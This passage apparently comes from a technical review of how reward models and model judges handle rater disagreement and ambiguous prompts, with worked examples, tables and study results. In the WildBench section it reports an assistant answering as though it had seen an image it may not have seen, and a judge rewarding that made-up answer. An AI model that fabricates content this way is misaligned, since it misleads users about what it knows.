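Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that vote. The spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain however many votes the model learns from.

This loss ignores ties and doesn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones. Zhang and colleagues use that information. They treat a rater's vote as depending on the difference between the two scores, rA − rB:

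- Between −0.5 and 0.5, the vote is a tie.
- From 0.5 to 1.5, A is slightly better.
- At 1.5 or more, A is significantly better.

The same thresholds with a minus sign apply to B. The difference also follows a normal curve, with mean μA − μB and standard deviation

√(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. In training, ρ equals the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned on separate data. The area under the curve between two thresholds gives the probability of each kind of vote.

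Training fits these probabilities to the whole distribution of votes, using a loss called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If v is the observed share of a vote and p is its predicted probability, the loss is the sum of v × ln(v/p) over the five possible votes. It is zero when every predicted probability equals the observed share.

Suppose the football raters all have strong preferences, six for A and four for B. The table compares two predictions, with ρ set to 0 for simplicity. The narrow one has a mean difference of 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. In the wide one, all three numbers are four times as large.

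| Vote | Observed | Narrow prediction | Wide prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 60% | 11% | 45% |
| A slightly better | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Tie | 0% | 37% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 0% | 19% | 9% |
| B significantly better | 40% | 4% | 27% |
| Loss | | 1.96 | 0.34 |

Both predictions give A a 60% chance of having the higher score, so the earlier loss is the same for both. The new loss is clearly lower for the wide prediction. That prediction still describes two camps poorly, because a normal curve peaks in the middle. More than a quarter of the predicted votes are ties or slight preferences, although nobody voted that way.

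To find disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues combine the means and the spreads:

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

A low value suggests disagreement. The researchers tuned λ on 500 pairs. If λ is 1, the value is −1.15 for the narrow prediction and −4.6 for the wide one. The gap between the means alone would wrongly suggest less disagreement in the wide prediction, where the gap is larger.

Their alternative replaces the normal curve with a classifier that predicts the share of raters who will give each score. This works for HelpSteer2, where raters score each response from 1 to 5. The method measures disagreement by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. If 60% of raters give "90 minutes" a 5 and the rest give it a 1, the product is 0.24, just below the maximum of 0.25. If everyone gives it a 3, the product is 0. The classifier can represent two opposed groups, but the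 product misses a split between 2s and 4s. The method also requires separate scores for each response, which MultiPref doesn't have.

### How well the predictions work as a filter

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these models could pick out strongly divided pairs better than ordinary reward models do. Any such filter needs a cut-off, and a stricter one wrongly flags fewer pairs but misses more divided ones. AUROC measures performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of divided pairs caught against the share of other pairs wrongly flagged, and guessing gives 0.5.

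The table also shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response that a rater preferred.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, range | 0.400 to 0.494 | 0.481 to 0.489 | 64% to 66% | 67% to 68% |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53% | 57% |
| Mean and variance, fitted to all votes | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66% | 68% |
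| Rating classifier | – | 0.648 | – | 66% |

The newer mean-and-variance model finds divided pairs better than any ordinary model, with no loss of accuracy. But each test set has so few divided pairs that these AUROCs are also uncertain by roughly 0.07 to 0.08 either way. The AUROC of 0.582 is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the classifier's lead over it could be due to chance.

An AUROC doesn't determine the error rates at a particular cut-off. The estimates of those rates in the next table assume that the filter's values for divided pairs and for other pairs follow normal distributions with equal variance. The last column uses Zhang and colleagues' figures for the share of all pairs that are strongly divided, 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

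| Filter | Others wrongly flagged to catch 50% | Others wrongly flagged to catch 80% | Divided pairs among those flagged, when catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, HelpSteer2 | 38% | 71% | 19% |
| Mean and variance, MultiPref | 34% | 67% | 15% |
| Rating classifier, HelpSteer2 | 30% | 62% | 23% |

Raters are strongly divided on about 150 of every 1,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. A classifier set to catch 75 of these would also flag about 250 others. Deleting every flagged pair would remove nearly a third of the data and still leave half of the strong disputes. The classifier is more useful for deciding which pairs to show to additional raters, since a wrong flag then only adds a few extra votes.

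### Disagreement is not ambiguity

A predictor trained on votes will flag disputes over refusals, answer length or formatting as readily as disputes over what the user meant. In Zhang and colleagues' coding of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs, length was a factor in 44% and an unclear prompt in 22%. Among the 50 prompts their classifier ranked most divisive in the WildBench benchmark, 21 involved a dispute over refusing and only 8 an unclear prompt.

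Such a filter would add little on the 1,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters diverge on about 240 of them, and an unclear prompt is a factor in about 53 of those disputes. Suppose the classifier is as likely to flag these 53 as other disputes of the same strength, and no more likely to flag the milder disputes than pairs on which raters agree. Its 325 flags would then include about 22 of the 53, while 325 pairs chosen at random would include about 17.

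A better AUROC would help only to a limited extent. A perfect detector of strongly divided pairs would flag 150 pairs, but only about 33 of them would involve an unclear prompt if the share is the same as for all diverging pairs. The rest would have other causes. To label ambiguity, a team would still have to ask a language model or raters how each flagged prompt could be read, and the team would miss ambiguous prompts on which the raters happened to agree.

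### Using the spread without a label

A predicted spread can be useful even when its cause is unknown. Siththaranjan and colleagues use it to estimate how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

An r² near 1 means that the prompts and responses explain nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower value means that hidden context explains more of it. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for its harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 for the two combined. The combined value is lower because raters judged helpfulness in one set and harmlessness in the other. The measure can compare datasets, but it doesn't identify individual ambiguous prompts.

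Training can also penalise responses whose predicted scores are widely spread. For this test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a model that predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, and they scored each response by the 1st percentile of that distribution. The harmful response then scored higher on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1% without this change and compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Agreement with raters on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model.

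On the football prompt, this approach could favor Response C, which gives both times. The range for Response A, "90 minutes", goes down to 0 because 40% of the raters get no value from it, while C is worth 8 to everyone. But the model has to learn that A has a wide spread and C a narrow one, and comparisons may not contain enough information for that.

### Why comparisons alone may not reveal the spread

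Fang and colleagues prove that votes for one response or the other don't determine a unique mean and variance for each response. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. The narrow and wide predictions for the football prompt are an example.

The problem is more serious when the goal is to find disputed prompts. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted vote. The data then cannot show whether the football prompt has a wider spread than some other prompt, and a filter depends on that comparison. Votes that record strength of preference reduce the difficulty, because the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 set a fixed scale. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues' model did better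 than the earlier version, though it also handled correlation differently.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. Let q1 be the chance that a response scores above the lower threshold τ1, and q2 the chance that it scores above the higher threshold τ2. Converting each chance into a position on the standard normal curve gives z1 = Φ⁻¹(q1) and z2 = Φ⁻¹(q2). Then

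σ = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2)

μ = τ1 + σz1

For example, with thresholds at 2 and 4, if 69% of raters score a response above 2 and 31% score it above 4, then z1 is 0.5 and z2 is −0.5. This gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If the shares are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is only about 0.5.

In the experiments, however, the anchor labels of poor, middling or good came from an existing reward model or a model judge, not from human raters. A judge that always assumed the question was about soccer would label "90 minutes" good and "60 minutes" poor, which would narrow the predicted spreads on a prompt where they should be wide. The human votes, used in the same training, would tend to widen them.

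Anchors improved accuracy in many of the tests. For 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, was 71.7% with Bradley-Terry, 73.2% with mean and variance but no anchors, and 80.4% with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a second benchmark, the same anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Only the anchored models were trained with the judge's labels, so some of the gain may come from copying a capable judge rather than estimating variance better. Fang and colleagues concentrate on accuracy, calibration and later training, so it is still unclear whether the new variances identify the pairs people disagree about.

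*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) leaves the same question open. Its model predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9, which could in principle show a split among annotators as two peaks. But each training pair has only a chosen and a rejected response, and a 60% chance of A winning fits many different distributions. A might be highly divisive, with 60% of people giving it a 9 and the rest a 1, while everyone gives B a 5. Or B might be mildly divisive, with 60% giving it a 4 and the rest a 6, while everyone gives A a 5. The main tests measure accuracy and calibration, and the model does well on both.

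HelpSteer2's ratings could provide human anchors without new annotation, since they already show how many raters scored each response above 2 and above 4. Strongly ambiguous prompts can still break the formula for σ. If six raters give "90 minutes" a 5 and four give it a 1, then 60% of the scores are above both thresholds, so z1 equals z2 and the formula divides by zero. A model trained on many responses would probably predict a very large spread instead, which would flag the dispute, but the exact number would mean little. The rating classifier avoids this problem because it can assign 60% probability to 5 and 40% to 1.

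## Removing disputed pairs from training data and benchmarks

A team that finds a disputed pair can drop it, keep the majority label, keep all the votes as a soft label, or mark it as a tie. For training data, the evidence favors correcting wrong labels and keeping some close calls, but no published experiment appears to compare the four choices on ambiguous prompts. In benchmarks, model judges seem to mark assistants down for asking what the user meant, which is a good reason to score ambiguous prompts separately but not to delete them.

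### Four ways to treat a disputed pair

The table shows what each choice does with six votes for "90 minutes" (A) and four for "60 minutes" (B).

| Choice | Score gap that training aims for | Works best when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None | Raters clicked carelessly | The model learns nothing from the prompt |
| Majority label | As large as possible | A minority missed an error | The four votes for B disappear |
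| Soft label (60% A, 40% B) | 0.41 | Tastes differ | A few votes give a noisy estimate |
| Tie | 0 | The responses are equally good | Strong preferences on both sides disappear |

One argument for dropping disputed pairs is that noisy labels can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a high score, as Wang and colleagues argue in describing HelpSteer2. The argument for keeping the majority label is that it corrects mistakes. If three raters each have an independent 20% chance of missing an error, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But nobody made a mistake on the football prompt, so its majority label only shows which sport more raters had in mind.

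A soft label keeps the minority's votes. Three votes on the football pair will be unanimous 28% of the time, but over many such prompts the soft labels still average 60%, whereas majority labels exaggerate the more common reading's share.

Soft labels also preserve wrong clicks. For this reason, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators. If people click the wrong button 5% of the time, three raters who actually agree will appear to split on 14% of pairs. Four will appear to split on 19%, but evenly on only about 1%. A fourth rater therefore helps mainly if the team treats a single dissenting vote as a possible mistake.

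Marking a tie pushes the scores for A and B together. Later training then doesn't change how likely the assistant is to give A relative to B, so a 60% majority doesn't turn into a near-certain answer. But no label comparing A with B can teach the model to prefer Response C, which gives both times.

### How HelpSteer2's filter works

HelpSteer2 combines dropping pairs with something close to majority labelling. Three people first rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings, then removed the pair if those ratings still differed by more than two points for either response.

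The last step removed about 10% of the pairs and raised the weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. Some of that rise is an automatic result of deleting the widest disagreements. Over the project, the researchers and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues describe the two-point limit as a compromise, because disagreement can reflect real differences in preference as well as misunderstandings.

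Like the HelpSteer3 filter, this one would probably turn the football split into unanimous agreement, since at least three of any five raters must have the same sport in mind. The vendor also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, which could exclude careful raters who often take the less common reading.

For a follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters had to choose between the two responses, with no option to declare a tie. On 22% of the pairs, the average preference rounded to zero, for example when two people slightly preferred A and one slightly preferred B. The researchers considered these pairs low-confidence and left them out of reward model training. Wang and colleagues do the same in HelpSteer3, although they include the pairs in the public release. Their earlier filter has already removed strong disagreements, so the pairs with a zero average contain only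 slight preferences. The rule therefore removes close calls, which may be worth keeping.

### Why close calls can help and contradictions can hurt

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs of summaries: those with the highest agreement between raters, those with the lowest, a mix covering a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. On 1,267 other pairs, the model trained on the mix was the most accurate and the model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was the least accurate. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summariser, the mix again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement pairs the worst.

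They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
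| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The random set and the range set had a similar mix of agreement levels, yet their correlations for factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, respectively. Differences of that size can evidently arise for reasons other than agreement levels, so the range set's lead over the highest-agreement set is not very reliable. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is more convincing, because the model trained on it came last on every measure in the table.

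Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree when one summary is much better, and that models learn only superficial lessons from such pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this plausible. During training, it changes the gap between two summaries' scores in proportion to the observed share of votes minus the share the model predicts. On a unanimous pair with one obviously bad summary, the model may soon predict 98%, which leaves a difference of only 0.02. If 70% of raters prefer one summary and the model predicts 50%, the difference is 0.20, and the model has to learn a subtler distinction to fit the votes. When raters split evenly, their votes push the score gap in opposite directions and cancel out.

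Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from public datasets in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In their early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models spurious patterns, such as the format of the text. They give no figures and call the finding under-studied, so it is more a warning from an experienced team than a measured result.

Suppose raters split evenly between two readings on many prompts, and a response with a bulleted list beats one without 55% of the time. The best-fitting model then gives no weight to the reading and adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, to the score of any response with a list.

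Liu and colleagues gave priority to pairs that a language model had labeled objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs when their annotators couldn't decide which response was better. In some conversations, the user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in different words. Dropping such a pair loses little information, since a choice between two similar questions provides almost no evidence about whether to ask one.

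Their curation helped. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs steadily raised scores. But the process corrected wrong labels as well as removing disputed pairs. Adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of those pairs had apparently been mislabeled rather than being impossible to judge.

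Reversing labels is riskier on ambiguous prompts. The automatic stage used reward models and model judges to decide which labels were wrong. If all of these models treated "football" as soccer, the stage could turn votes for "60 minutes" into votes for "90 minutes".

These results are compatible because raters can disagree about pairs for different reasons. A wide gap between HelpSteer2 ratings may mean that a rater missed an error. Gooding and Mansoor's raters all knew that they were judging summaries, so most of their low-agreement pairs were probably close in quality. Liu and colleagues' conflicting pairs had opposite labels and nothing in the input to explain why. Disputed pairs from ambiguous prompts are most like these, so adding more of them without recording how each rater interpreted the prompt probably won't bring the benefit that pairs of similar quality did in the summary study.

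### Letting more than one response win

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner hides other valid responses. Their opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

Three of the study's 20 Malaysian participants judged each of 107 prompts. They marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, instead of picking the best. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. On those prompts, keeping only the most widely accepted response would discard other acceptable ones.

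That percentage is weaker evidence of shared views than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Their written reasons are more informative. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace norms.

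A reward model gives the losing response a lower score. It doesn't delete the response, though the study's language might suggest that it does. Later training can still make the difference in scores decisive. People can also find two responses acceptable and still have good reason to prefer one.

The accept-or-reject form nevertheless has an advantage for ambiguous prompts. On the football prompt, six people would accept A, four would accept B, and presumably all ten would accept C. Response C would then rank first, whereas a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons ranks it second. A team could collect these judgments alongside ordinary preferences without first identifying the ambiguous prompts.

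### What a filtered model doesn't learn

If a filter removes the prompts on which people disagree, the reward model has to score responses to them by extrapolating from clear prompts, where a clarifying question usually wastes the user's time.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that compare a direct answer with a clarifying question. On each of the 900 clear prompts, 95% of raters prefer the answer. On each of the 100 ambiguous prompts, 60% prefer the question. A filter that requires 80% agreement removes every ambiguous prompt. In the remaining pairs, raters almost always prefer the direct answer, so a model trained on them will probably learn to answer ambiguous prompts directly too.

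Existing benchmarks may not reveal this drawback. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate the prompts in five public preference datasets. It rated 35% of the prompts in the original HelpSteer dataset as average or worse, which the researchers interpret as a sign of missing context or unclear intent. They then built a smaller mixture by selecting for high-quality prompts, useful task types and pairs whose labels agreed with a reward model.

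The new mixture was 30% smaller than the best individual dataset and did better on key benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code. These benchmarks don't test whether a model detects an unclear request, so an assistant could improve on them while getting worse at responding to the football prompt. A developer who plans to remove prompts with low ratings should set some aside and compare how the assistant responds to them before and after the change.

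### How model judges treat disputed pairs

Many benchmarks use a model judge to decide which of two assistants gave the better response. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge should declare a tie when people are likely to disagree. They gave a judge the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, tested it on pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and recorded how often it named a winner.

| How human raters voted | Winner named, MultiPref | Winner named, HelpSteer2 |
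|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner less often when people agreed on a tie, so it could sometimes tell when two responses were equally good. But it named a winner on strongly divided pairs about as often as on pairs where people agreed on a preference. The two groups of strongly divided pairs probably contain only about 55 and 75 examples, so their percentages are uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The results rule out a judge that usually declares a tie on divided pairs, but not one that names a winner slightly less often on them.

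A judge can be right to name a winner in a disputed pair, since three of four raters may have preferred that response. It becomes a problem if the judge consistently favors one approach. In MultiPref disputes over whether to refuse a request, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, those that plainly said they couldn't comply lost 71% of comparisons.

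To test underspecified prompts, Zhang and colleagues used CocoNot, a collection of requests that an assistant shouldn't simply carry out. They selected responses that CocoNot's evaluation had accepted, and GPT-4o separated those that gave several answers from those that asked for clarification. A model judge scored each response individually. Responses with several answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions.

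This suggests that the judge would rate Response C above "Which kind of football do you mean?" However, the two averages may cover different prompts. A model can do little with a request to summarise a missing document except ask for it, but it can easily answer a question with two common meanings both ways. Comparing both approaches on the same prompts would remove this problem. Under its instructions, GPT-4o also counted any answer with "multiple perspectives" as giving several answers, which could include a balanced reply to a clear question. The judge was given only one turn, so its ratings couldn't reflect whether a clarifying question would lead to a better answer.

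### The 50 most divisive WildBench prompts

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in WildBench, which uses a model judge to score answers to real users' prompts. They used their rating classifier to predict how divisive five leading models' responses would be, averaged the predictions for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages.

Of these, 21 (42%) involved a dispute over whether to refuse, and eight (16%) involved an underspecified prompt. In the refusal disputes, the judge always preferred the response that complied. On six of the eight underspecified prompts, one of the models asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other model's response in five of those six.

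Six comparisons is a very small sample. If the judge had no preference, a clarifying response would still lose at least five of the six 11% of the time. The true loss rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. The 16% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 29%, and it describes the prompts that the classifier ranked highest rather than WildBench as a whole.

Two examples help explain the scores. One user asked for three Spanish translations of an obscure, suggestive phrase. GPT-4 Turbo noted the ambiguity, gave three translations and scored 8 out of 10, while Gemini 1.5 asked what the phrase meant and scored 2. Another user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for its value. GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view the image, asked the user to type out the integral, and scored 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered as though it had seen the picture and scored 8. If it hadn't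 seen the picture, the judge gave the higher score to a response that made up the integral.

A strong bias on even a few prompts can affect a close ranking. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's prompts are ambiguous, and two assistants are equally good on the rest. One always asks for clarification on the ambiguous prompts, and the other always guesses. If the judge prefers the guess five times out of six, the assistant that asks wins 46.7% of all comparisons instead of 50%. The models in these tests date from 2024, so anyone relying on a current judge should repeat the comparison.

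### Should benchmarks include only agreed prompts?

Zhang and colleagues propose that general tests of ability should use only prompts on which people largely agree. This would stop a benchmark from penalising an assistant for following a reasonable policy, such as asking for clarification whenever a request is unclear. It would also make scores easier to interpret, because a loss would more often mean the response was worse.

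The objection to removing disputed pairs is that real requests are often unclear. Language models classified about half of the queries in Malaviya and colleagues' study as needing more context, although far fewer had several readings. A benchmark without unclear requests can't measure how well an assistant handles them, and it gives developers less reason to improve this. Automatic removal would also delete many ordinary prompts, because predictions of disagreement are only modestly accurate.

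Reporting two scores would address most of both concerns. The main score would cover prompts on which annotators agree, and a separate score would cover ambiguous prompts whose possible readings people have checked. For the ambiguous prompts, evaluators could record how often the assistant guesses, covers several readings or asks a question, and whether its response suits each reading. A developer could then see when two assistants are equally capable but handle unclear requests differently. Deleting the ambiguous prompts would hide that difference, and including them in a single score would let the judge's bias determine which approach scores higher.

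### How newer benchmarks score ties

*RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model gives a chosen response a higher score than a rejected one. Every example has a preferred response, so a model gets no credit for giving equal scores to two equally good responses.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) adds a group of prompts called Ties, each with several correct answers. The score depends partly on whether every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked correct answers.

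Suppose a reward model scores "90 minutes" at 1.4, "60 minutes" at 1.0, and "40 minutes", which is wrong for both sports, at 0.2. If the first two answers both count as correct, the model passes both parts, because the lower correct answer leads the wrong one by 0.8 and the correct answers differ by only 0.4. If the scores are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the ranking is the same and the model still passes the first part, but it fails the second because it favors one reading over the other by 2.0, while the lower correct answer leads the wrong one by only 0.5.

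The Ties category contains only about 100 of the benchmark's 1,865 examples but counts for a sixth of the overall score. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, lists Ties among the benchmark's six categories, but *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because it doesn't fit that study's test format. Other recent benchmarks largely avoid disputes. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, which *Diffusion Reward Models* also uses, concentrate on questions with checkable answers.

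Liu and colleagues report Ties scores for their own models and 12 leading alternatives. Their best model ranks first in the other five categories, but it scores 83.9 on Ties, compared with 90.6 for the leader. Training mostly on pairs with a clear winner could explain the lower score. Model size is at least as likely a cause, since the leader has 70 billion parameters and theirs has 8 billion. Within one family of their models, the Ties score rises from 34.0 at 0.6 billion parameters to 72.9 at 8 billion. Ties has only about 100 prompts, so a score near 84 is uncertain by roughly seven points either way.

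A prompt with several correct answers can have only one reading, so the Ties group doesn't test ambiguity directly. A benchmark for ambiguous prompts could apply the Ties rule to A and B, and also require C, which serves both users, to score at least as high as either.

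## Adding the missing context to preference data

A team can write down the information a prompt left out and keep the votes instead of deleting the disputed pair. On the football prompt, a six-to-four split becomes six votes for "90 minutes" with the note "the user means association football" and four for "60 minutes" with the note "the user means American football". The votes within each group then agree. Reward models can learn to use such notes when the notes state plainly what matters, but guessing the missing information has helped much less.

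Pitis and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024 as a way of settling the context and then judging the responses within it. A context can be a reading of the prompt, a fact about the user or a criterion such as "uses a formal tone". The method therefore covers differences in taste as well as in how people read the prompt.

### Intents, prompts and utilities

In their model, a user has an intent i and writes a prompt x that conveys only part of it. Each response y has a utility u(i, y), its value to someone with that intent. A rater infers an intent from the prompt and votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these utilities in place of a reward model's scores.

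A context z narrows down the possible intents. If p(z) is the chance that context z applies to people who write this prompt, the value of a response to the prompt is its average over contexts:

u(x, y) = sum over contexts of p(z) × u(x, z, y)

With the earlier values for the football answers, this average ranks Response C (both times) first, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the pooled votes ranks A ("90 minutes") first.

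Labeling the context doesn't fully solve the problem of measuring C's value. Raters thinking of soccer prefer A to C whether C is worth 8 or 5 to them. In this model, they choose A about 88% of the time if C is worth 8 and more than 99% of the time if it is worth 5. Distinguishing these cases takes many votes within each context, from raters whose occasional choices of C follow the model's formula.

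### Splitting the error in two

A reward model can misjudge the responses within a context, or it can misjudge which context applies. For each context, let g be the true score gap between two responses and h the gap the model predicts. Let p be the context's true probability and q the model's estimate. The overall gaps are the sums of pg and qh. Adding and subtracting the sum of ph gives

sum of pg − sum of qh = sum of p(g − h) + sum of h(p − q)

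The size of a total can't exceed the combined sizes of its parts, so

size of the error ≤ sum of p|g − h| + sum of |h||p − q|

The sum of p|g − h| is the judging error, and the sum of |h||p − q| is the context error.

Suppose two contexts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and true gaps of +10 and −10. The true overall gap is 6 − 4 = 2. A model predicts gaps of +8 and −8 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its overall gap is 6.4 − 1.6 = 4.8. The table compares this model with two partly corrected versions.

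| Model | Overall gap | Actual error | Judging error | Context error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Correct probabilities, original gaps | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct gaps, original probabilities | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The bound is well above the original model's error because the model's gaps are too small, which partly offsets its overconfidence about the context. Correcting only the gaps lowers the bound from 5.2 to 4 but raises the actual error from 2.8 to 4.

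These averages also understate how much a wrong interpretation increases the error for an individual user. For someone who means American football, the true gap is −10. A model given this context predicts −8 and is off by 2, while a model that interprets the prompt as being about soccer predicts +8 and is off by 18.

The bound holds for any set of contexts, including useless ones. With no contexts, all the error comes from judging the responses. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is A", which makes judging trivial but makes guessing the context as hard as answering the prompt. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. The most useful contexts to collect are probably those that apply to many prompts without stating which response is preferred.

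### Pairs that reverse when the context changes

The method works only if reward models use the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and the better response changes with the context.

One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C, manganese and the topping's origins in 1960s Canada, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first response is better if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if it is economic impact. A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario that implies it. For this prompt, the user is a student writing for either a nutrition class or a business competition.

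Neither response is actually a five-paragraph essay. Each is a single opening paragraph, so a rater judging overall quality might reject both.

The pineapple prompt is underspecified but not ambiguous, since both students want an essay in favor of pineapple and differ only in what it should emphasise. The prompt is probably typical of the dataset. The researchers started with about 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer, a filter that would probably have excluded "How long is a football game?" GPT-4 Turbo then wrote the criteria, responses and scenarios and rejected examples that failed its own checks. About 11,200 prompts remained, and the researchers set aside 1,000 for testing.

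Each response is preferred in one of its two contexts, so a model that ignores the context should be right about half the time. The table shows the share of test pairs on which each model chose the labeled response. The context-aware model is Mistral RM after further training on RPR.

| Judge | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 0.523 | 0.876 | 0.773 |
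| Mistral RM, 7B | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| Context-aware model, 7B | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 0.516 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.502 | 0.901 | 0.748 |
| The researchers, 100 pairs per version | – | 0.970 | 0.950 |

Existing models clearly used the context, though they did worse when they had to work out the criterion from a scenario. GPT-4 Turbo's figures may understate its ability, because it scored each response separately and the researchers broke ties at random.

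The trained model's impressive scores of 0.985 and 0.962 came from a test that is easy by design. Pitis and colleagues avoided doubtful cases, which made the right choice fairly obvious once the context was known. The model had also trained on thousands of examples produced by the same process. On Multifaceted Bench, a dataset it had not trained on, its accuracy with context was 0.787, compared with 0.679 for Mistral RM.

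Training took about eight hours on one GPU and used roughly 20,000 RPR examples and 13,000 ordinary preference pairs with generic contexts such as "Overall quality" or "N/A". Without context, the model agreed with 77.2% of Chatbot Arena votes, almost the same as Mistral RM's 77.6%. The ordinary pairs may have helped it keep this general ability.

### When models ignore the context

Pitis and colleagues also told the models to favor bad responses, saying they needed examples of how an assistant should not reply. A model that followed this instruction would usually choose the response that people had rejected. On Chatbot Arena, UltraRM still chose the one people had preferred 71.9% of the time, compared with its usual 77.1%. Reversing all its usual choices would have lowered the figure to about 23%. The context-aware model chose the preferred response 51.8% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 39.3% and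 the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct 35.2%.

In another test, the researchers asked for nonsensical responses and random ratings. They took 50% as the ideal score, and the context-aware model came close, at 53.5% on Chatbot Arena. This test is harder to interpret because a model could follow the instruction either by rating at random or by preferring the more nonsensical response. The second approach would give a score below 50%, which may be why Llama 3 Instruct scored 28.9% on another dataset.

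Newer reward models still have trouble with stated preferences. Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 of them in *RMGAP*, using prompts that each called for one of four responses in different styles. One prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation of it for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best pairwise accuracy was 70.0% (chance is 50%), and the best accuracy at choosing among all four responses was 49.3% (chance is 25%). Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and some of the style differences may be subtle, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those on RPR.

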